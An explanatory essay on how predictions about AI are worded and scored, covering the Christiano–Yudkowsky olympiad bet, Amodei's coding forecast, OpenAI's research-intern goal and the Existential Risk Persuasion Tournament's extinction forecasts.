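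The two predictions had different outcomes partly because the 2025 exam was so uneven in difficulty. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and problem 6 at 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50. DeepMind's earlier system had already solved a problem rated 40, so Epoch AI concluded that the new models had mainly become more reliable. An exam with a more typical range of difficulty would have given a better idea of their limits.

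### Other questions about the same medal

Forecasters had several other questions open on an AI gold medal, and the same July results did not settle them all the same way.

| Question | Condition that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI succeeded | Yes |
| Manifold, on public models | People could use the AI before the contest | No |
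| Polymarket | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | No, judging by the final prices |
| Metaculus | The AI is open source | Still open after the contest |

Traders had bet about $1 million on the Polymarket question, according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. The question's headline and first sentence mentioned only an AI winning gold, but its rules named two resolution sources, the AIMO Prize and the Grand Challenge. The AIMO Prize was for open-source AI, and the Grand Challenge called for entrants to release their systems as open source before the first day of the contest. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had done so. Late trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, which implies that the market resolved no. If so, this is a clear case of spurious resolution, because a trader who correctly forecast the July results could still have lost their whole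 stake.

Yudkowsky noticed this problem in 2021. When he read the Grand Challenge's rules, he called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist. Polymarket nevertheless listed the question again for 2026 with the same two sources, as Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also has the open-source condition, but in the headline, where forecasters will see it.

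These conditions may help explain why the odds varied so much before the contest. Manifold's traders gave the event in the bet a 45 percent chance on July 12, while some other markets were at about 18 percent, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

The market on public models led to a subtler dispute. After the contest, a professor reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, reached gold with the right scaffolding, a program that prompts the model repeatedly and has it check its work. The market's author kept the answer at no, arguing in Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* that people who had seen the solutions might have let them influence the method. The author also promised to pay "yes" bettors twice what they would have won if the identical method earned gold or nearly gold on the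 2026 problems. This is a good way to handle a contested ruling because the author stated in advance what evidence would show the ruling to be wrong.

The market on the bet itself had looser rules than any of these. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged success, and a trader on Manifold complained that this biased it toward yes. The two men had also worded their predictions differently. Christiano wrote about an AI built before the contest, Yudkowsky about a capability that existed by the end of 2025. A model tested in December might have been trained on the July solutions. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a test, "we just weren't predicting the same event". In December 2024 Manifold had annulled a parallel cash-prize version of the market because it thought the criteria were too weak. The play-money version survived because the July results satisfied both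 wordings.

### How far a "yes" should move an observer

Suppose that an observer initially thinks Christiano and Yudkowsky are equally good guides to the future. After the event, the observer should multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

If an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 2 to 1 in favor of Yudkowsky  
If no AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10, or 1.1 to 1 in favor of Christiano

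A "yes" therefore raises the observer's confidence in Yudkowsky from 50 to 67 percent, while a "no" would have raised confidence in Christiano only to 52 percent. Christiano described these as gains of one bit and an eighth of a bit of credit, where one bit doubles the odds. An observer who started at 4 to 1 in favor of Christiano would still favor him by 2 to 1 after the "yes". An observer who started at even odds would need five independent wins of this size to become more than 95 percent confident in Yudkowsky.

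Both forecasts did worse than a forecast of 50 percent, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Yudkowsky's score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. One event is too few to judge a forecaster by, and better-informed people were surprised as well. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had once thought gold in 2025 "really unlikely".

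A reader of Christiano's post objected that doubling the odds was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested multiplying them by about 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed, moved his advice about doubling to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

### What the bet tested

The factor of 2 compares two people's guesses about a mathematics contest. To compare their theories, an observer needs to know how likely the gold medal was if AI progress is gradual and how likely it was if progress is abrupt. Neither theory gives these probabilities. For instance, someone who put them at 10 and 12 percent, and who had considered the two theories equally likely, would now give abrupt progress only a 55 percent chance of being right.

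Christiano gave reasons in 2022 to expect his forecast and Yudkowsky's to be close. His theory was that progress is gradual in crowded fields with heavy investment, but few people were then working on AI that proves theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. He called the bet "mostly just a brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

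In the same post, however, Christiano committed to a large change of mind. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. The first change multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the factor by which the two men differed. Few forecasters write down beforehand how a result would change their views, though doing so makes the result much harder to reinterpret later. But Christiano also wrote that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and he gave no figure for that case, which is the one that occurred.

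In a July 2025 comment, Christiano blamed his very low first estimates on the common mistake of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own domain, and on Yudkowsky having picked the topic where they differed most. He thought this had probably lowered his final figure too. But he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been fast, near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Before the result, Yudkowsky had told traders on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. In the end, the market resolved on Christiano's confirmation. A reader who returned to the 2022 post after the result had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

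Someone who expects gradual progress can point out that AI reached silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, and that much of the second step was better reliability. Someone who expects abrupt progress can point out that the median predicted date for an AI gold medal, as Mowshowitz relays it, moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later. Progress since then has been faster still. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt cautioned that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years, but by late 2026 AI systems were solving research problems as well. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, that October. This is strong evidence that people underestimated AI in mathematics,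 but weaker evidence on the point in dispute, which was whether the economy will give several years' warning before AI becomes dangerous.

Christiano did offer a bet closer to that point. He put at least a 25 percent chance on automation causing four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045. This bet was more relevant but less rigorous, a common trade-off, because both men would have had to agree that the growth figures felt real and that automation was responsible. Christiano acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 "unless the world ends", and therefore proposed to pay once the end looked too close to allow four more years of growth.

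## Company leaders' predictions about coding and "powerful AI"

Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote down their forecasts with probabilities, but the heads of AI companies more often make predictions in interviews where nobody asks them to define their terms. On March 10, 2025, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how AI would affect jobs. Amodei used programming as his example and described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, choose its overall design and judge whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

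The remark has a number and a time limit, which is more than most predictions about AI offer. But it leaves four things open:

- Whose code: "the code" might mean all the software in the world or only Anthropic's. Amodei began with "what we are finding", which suggests that he was generalizing from his own company.
- Lines or value: a thousand routine lines outweigh ten crucial ones if people simply count lines.
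- Written or accepted: programmers may discard much of what an AI system writes. A stricter count includes only code that they merge, meaning that they add it to the shared code base.
- The date: counting from the talk, the six months ended on September 10, 2025. Amodei gave no probability, so this could have been either a best guess or an outer limit.

### Four readings of one sentence

A few days before the six months were up, The Information published *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, for which it asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F and, drawing on industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but companies' own figures also fall short of the prediction. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025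 that AI generated about 30 percent of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 percent of new code at Google.

The best estimates for Anthropic itself in 2025 come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, published that October after talking to Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an official count for 2026.

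| Reading | Autumn 2025 | 2026 | Right by September 10, 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40 percent | 50 percent of new code at Google | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50 percent | More than 80 percent in May | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 | 90 percent or more, by its leaders' estimates | Possibly |
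| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90 percent | Company average above 80 percent | Probably |

The fairest of these readings counts merged code at Anthropic. It gives Amodei the benefit of the doubt about whose code he meant, and it matches what programmers usually mean by writing code. On that reading the prediction failed, and the share still had not clearly reached 90 percent eight months after the deadline. Anthropic notes that its figure is conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

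Redwood Research took Amodei's middle estimate to be about four and a half months and inferred that he would have given the prediction a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months. At 65 percent, the Brier score is 0.42 if the prediction is judged by merged code at Anthropic, which makes it false, and 0.12 if a few teams are enough to make it true. Redwood Research's author had expected the prediction to fail and claimed a little over one bit of credit from Amodei. Yudkowsky gained about as much from the olympiad gold medal, and both results are equally weak evidence about anything larger.

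Nobody has scored the prediction by the value of the code AI writes. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

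### Amodei's account of the result

Amodei has described the outcome in several ways. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Only the top of that range would meet his prediction. In October, on stage with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

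The correction did not spread as widely as the claim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported that the figure held for "most teams", but Redwood Research believed that it held only for a minority. Redwood Research did not blame the journalists, and was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit that his prediction was wrong than by the error itself.

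Amodei discussed the prediction again in early 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer programmers. He listed several claims stronger than his prediction but weaker than that one, such as AI writing all the code, or doing 90 percent of a programmer's tasks from start to finish.

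The distinction is sound, and the March 2025 transcript supports it, because Amodei said then that programmers would still have work to do. But it doesn't answer The Information and Redwood Research, which had both scored his claim about code. Unlike Tetlock's experts, who often said they had almost been right, Amodei said the event had happened, but he changed where it was supposed to happen.

A question with a definite answer would have been easy to write:

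> Will Claude have written at least 90 percent of the lines merged into Anthropic's code base between August 11 and September 10, 2025, according to a count that Anthropic publishes by October 31?

This would almost certainly have resolved no, or gone unanswered if Anthropic had chosen not to publish the figure. The question would also have been fairly uninformative. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, have long written nearly all the software that computers run, and Amodei agreed that the share of lines written by AI is a poor guide to productivity. A company could also raise the figure by having Claude write more code that nobody needs. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several other measures together, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital such as computers.

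Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to publish a figure in a more formal document and explain how it was measured. Anthropic did both in *When AI builds itself*. According to a footnote, its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80 percent counts only lines merged to production. In January 2026, insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 100 percent. The footnote removed most of the ambiguity, but it came more than eight months after the deadline.

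### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made a much bigger written forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House in its AI policy recommendations that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The table paraphrases the four properties it said such systems would have.

| Property | What an outsider can check | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect equal to or above a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | New results in fields where people can verify them | Seems met in mathematics; no agreed test for most other fields |
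| Use of every interface open to a person doing digital work: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet | Each ability separately | Seems met if basic competence is enough and several products may share the work |
| Independent work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, with questions when needed | Success rates on tasks of known length | Met for hours; days and weeks depend on how one counts |
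| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Demonstrations | Cannot be judged, because Anthropic set no standard of performance |

Mathematics is the easiest discipline to judge because a proof is either right or wrong. AI systems have now proved research conjectures such as local smoothing. Biology is harder because it may take years of experiments to learn what a discovery is worth. Amodei told Patel that his one remaining doubt, even over long periods, concerned work whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. It would also be hardest to tell whether his forecast had come true for this kind of work.

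Nobel Prize winners are also known for choosing good problems, and Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing goals. It tested a narrower skill, choosing the next step in an investigation. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude's suggestion above the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion higher only about 20 percent of the time. The results suggest that in the spring of 2026 Claude could often have proposed a better step when a researcher had gone wrong, but seldom when the researcher had chosen well.

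The property about long tasks has a different difficulty, because a task's length depends on whose time one counts. Anthropic describes a software failure that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, but the work would normally have taken a person two or three days. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, goes by the time a person would need. It put the Claude model Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure. But that is the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time, a success rate too low for a company to accept from an employee.

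The deadline is also vague. "Early 2027" could end in March or in June, and a system might "emerge" when a company trains it privately or when the public can use it. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that month, Amodei described nearly the same abilities but expected them in two years, three, or "maybe four", with 70 or 80 percent confidence, which extends the window to March 2029. If powerful AI has not clearly arrived by the summer of 2027, critics of the forecast can cite the early 2027 deadline while defenders cite the 2029 one.

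Adding detail to the four properties would help only a little, because any tests precise enough to be clear would probably have looked dated by 2026. Anthropic could instead name a few outside experts now and agree to accept their interpretation of the existing wording. It would have to do this before the prediction window ends, because afterward both sides will know which experts they want.

### OpenAI's research intern

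OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to avoid this kind of argument by setting a dated goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying the company would aim for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and define what that meant, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". OpenAI also set a smaller goal for September 2026.

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this goal as "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers". Altman called it "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant". Both warned that the dates could be wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before, according to the transcript (OpenAI, 2025). In a written version, Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI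 models. None of these statements included a test for deciding whether the goal had been met.

The description became clearer over the following months. By March 2026 Pachocki was calling the intern a system that people could delegate tasks to "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. When an interviewer asked the next month how OpenAI would know it had succeeded, Pachocki said an intern differed from a full researcher in how long it could work mostly on its own and how specific its instructions had to be (Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026)). The distinction is reasonable, but he didn't specify a number of hours or a success rate.

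On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month, Altman told developers at the company's annual event, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

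As evidence, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents were succeeding more often at tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

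Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on which description of the goal one uses. The original aim was to speed up its researchers meaningfully, and OpenAI reports that many of its staff feel that agents do. OpenAI meets the September definition if its agents can finish some tasks of a few days with people steering them. It is less certain that OpenAI has met the stricter description, an intern that works mostly on its own. The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) asked its own question about a research intern, which required an "autonomous" system. In October it put the probability at only 43 percent, largely because it could not tell whether OpenAI's announcement qualified.

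Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the grade. In OpenAI's favor, the phrase about "a few days" was public six months before the deadline, and the company disclosed the figures on human intervention that its critics now use. But the words "under human direction" made the goal easier, and OpenAI introduced them when it announced that it had reached the goal.

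### Warnings and forecasts

A sympathetic reader may feel that Amodei was right on the main point, which was to tell an audience of policy experts that AI would soon transform programming. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Fifteen months later it wrote more than 80 percent. Someone who had believed the prediction completely would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who had dismissed it. Amodei told Patel that he was sending a "message of urgency", and he had admitted at the Council on Foreign Relations that people might spend ten years laughing at him. If critics punish every missed date, executives will stop giving dates, and the public will know less about what executives expect.

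However, the company leaders later claimed success, which they would have had no reason to do if these remarks were only warnings. Amodei told a conference audience that his had proved "absolutely true". OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal and, two sentences later, that it was making strong progress toward the automated researcher planned for 2028. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and they gain customers when people believe that progress is fast and that the company foresaw it. Anthropic also included its date for powerful AI in advice to a government, which might plan differently for 2027 than for 2029. An exact percentage can be as vague as Kent's "serious possibility" if the person who gave it can decide later what it was a percentage of.

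Redwood Research worried that its own criticism would discourage predictions, and promised to go out of its way to praise executives who made meaningful short-term ones. It suggested forecasting the next three to twelve months, including which programming tasks AI will be able to do without help. OpenAI has a good opportunity to try this with its automated researcher, which is due in fifteen months. The company could still publish the tasks the system must complete, how much help people may give it, and who will check the results.

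## The forecasting tournament on human extinction

The most serious public claims about AI often lack a number or a time limit, so outsiders can't score them as they can Amodei's coding prediction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No later event could show the statement to be mistaken. Like an if-then commitment, it could attract both people who put the risk at one in a thousand this century and people who expect AI to kill everyone within ten years.

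Many people in the field also quote a personal "probability of doom", or p(doom), often without giving a date or saying what they count as doom. Two people who both say 10 percent may therefore be predicting very different things. One may mean a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, while the other means a 10 percent chance that people at some point, perhaps centuries from now, lose control of their future but continue to live in comfort.

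More careful estimates can also match by coincidence. Rose Hadshar's comparison of published figures lists 5 percent from both the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, but Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and the survey's runs to 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10 percent runs to 2120 and covers "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which some people could survive.

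### Putting numbers on extinction

From June to October 2022, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect estimates that people could compare. The participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good estimates that both groups agreed on.

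The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with members of their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. The institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. AI had to be the direct or proximate cause. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is a later study that used the same definition. It explains that this includes deaths that would have been extremely unlikely if AI had not been substantially involved in the year before. The table gives the median forecasts from Hadshar's summary.

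| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The definitions removed most of the ambiguity in p(doom), but they also changed the question somewhat. Some forecasters argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Someone who found this convincing could give a tiny probability of extinction and still expect something terrible. A disaster with 6,000 survivors would not count as extinction, and neither would a future in which AI systems ruled over billions of people against their will. The forecasts for catastrophe better show how worried the two groups were.

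Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong. In support of the second explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

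Some participants gave simpler explanations in comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question before they came. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls.

The experts' 3 percent comes from only about 30 AI experts, not a broad poll of AI researchers. Among the experts in all subjects, 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

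The answer format may also affect forecasts, even when a question gives a date and defines its terms. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

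### Paying people to predict one another

A question about human extinction has the same flaw as the question about the world ending in 2024, because if the answer is yes, nobody will be alive to pay or collect a prize for predicting it.

Survival is hardly more helpful. If people are still here in 2100, an observer can compare the probabilities that the two groups gave to that outcome:

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.03

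An observer who had trusted both groups equally would then be 50.7 percent confident in the superforecasters, after waiting 78 years. The 2030 forecasts would separate the groups even less.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for something that organizers can measure immediately:

1. Recruit people with good records who want to be accurate.
2. Divide them into groups that cannot confer with each other.
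3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. Pay each person more the closer their prediction is to that median.

If everyone expects the other group to research the question honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. But forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Once they agree on any of these, none of them gains by changing their own figure. However, if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same figure, they have to do it too if they want to win.

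Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters an incentive to agree similar to that of UMA's token holders, so it depends on choosing better participants and keeping the groups separate. Friends in opposite groups could still coordinate their answers, and a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has an incentive to copy that bias.

Forecasters who are scored on predicting another group's forecasts also have a reason to ignore private knowledge. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should disregard it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams work for facts, which spread easily once one person has found them. They are less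 reassuring for forecasts of extinction from AI, where people have read the same arguments and disagree about whether they are any good. If the others will reject a sound argument, someone who recognizes that it is sound still scores best by predicting that they will reject it.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 with the Brier score, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, though reciprocal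 scoring did slightly worse on a second measure that used each forecaster's full range of estimates.

The experiment is good evidence that people try harder when someone will compare their answers with those of a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the panel was forecasting events less than a month away, which superforecasters had already shown they could do well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also points out that participants were matching a fixed panel of experts, which is closer to a different method that uses a stand-in for the unknown answer.

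Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Only the predictions about others counted toward the reciprocal score, so the score did not directly reward honest answers about extinction. The participants with the best scores were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts.

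The superforecasters' advantage is weak evidence that the lower figures are more accurate, because it came from predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score may mostly reflect familiarity with each other's views.

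### Short-term records

Another approach is to find out who forecasts well over a few years and give more weight to their views on 2100. The tournament included many short-term questions for this purpose, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy study. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

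| What AI was tested on | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. The gold medal alone favors the experts by 3.7 to 1 as guides to AI progress, by the method used for Christiano's bet. The other three results also favor the experts, but they are not independent, since a single improvement in language models could raise all of these scores.

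The experts did not have this lead on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which then did not happen. Forecasters who expect nothing unusual will score well on such questions until an unlikely event occurs.

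The institute found that every correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks was close to zero. So neither the least worried participants' good record at predicting their peers nor the experts' better record on AI benchmarks shows whose extinction forecast to believe. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

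That question has a single named judge, who might change his mind about the term or decline to comment. The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in the summer of 2025, instead asks whether more than half of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. To qualify, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance, and expected it around 2050 if it happens. The vote settles whatever the definition leaves open, but the forecasters are also the ones voting, so they could partly be predicting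 their own future opinions.

Forecasts about AI can also go out of date quickly. In the survey that opened on April 20, 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

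Panelists have slightly raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. The institute asked for these ratings twice, nine months apart, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the probability of one event assuming another has occurred. If what happens by 2030 would greatly change someone's estimate of the probability of extinction, it is a useful sign of the risk, though not a conclusive one.

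The wording needs as much care as in any other question. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 1 percent, more than four times the same group's earlier median for extinction from AI. But the new question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not require AI to be the cause. The median superforecaster in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1 percent, so some of the apparent increase may come from including other causes.

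Conditional forecasts also mix a policy's effects with the circumstances that lead governments to adopt it. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks. Forecasters may give a higher number than they would without the requirement, because governments are more likely to act when deaths are rising. Similarly, a high forecast of AI risk "if Congress passes a strict AI law" might only reflect an expectation that Congress would wait for a disaster before passing one. People who want to learn what a policy would do should ask forecasters to assume that it takes effect immediately, with everything else as it is now.

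To find events that would serve as useful indicators, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Of the questions that resolve in 2030, superforecasters and experts both found one about AI taking away people's basic freedoms the most informative. It resolves yes if AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1 percent of the population for more than a year, or preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

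The eight superforecasters in the study put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent on average, and would multiply this by 13.4 after a yes. The experts started at 16.8 percent and would multiply by 1.9. To see what a no would do, suppose that both groups give the event a 5 percent chance. Each group's present estimate has to be the average of its two possible future ones, weighted by how likely they are. For the superforecasters:

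After a yes: 0.25 × 13.4 = 3.35 percent  
After a no: (0.25 − 0.05 × 3.35) / 0.95 = 0.09 percent

The same calculation for the experts gives the second row.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 3.35% | 0.09% |
| Experts | 16.8% | 31.9% | 16.0% |

If the answer is yes, the experts' estimate would be about 10 times the superforecasters', down from 67 times, but the difference in percentage points would grow from about 17 to 29. Whether the event would bring the groups closer together therefore depends on how one measures disagreement. The most likely answer is no, in which case the experts would hardly change their estimate.

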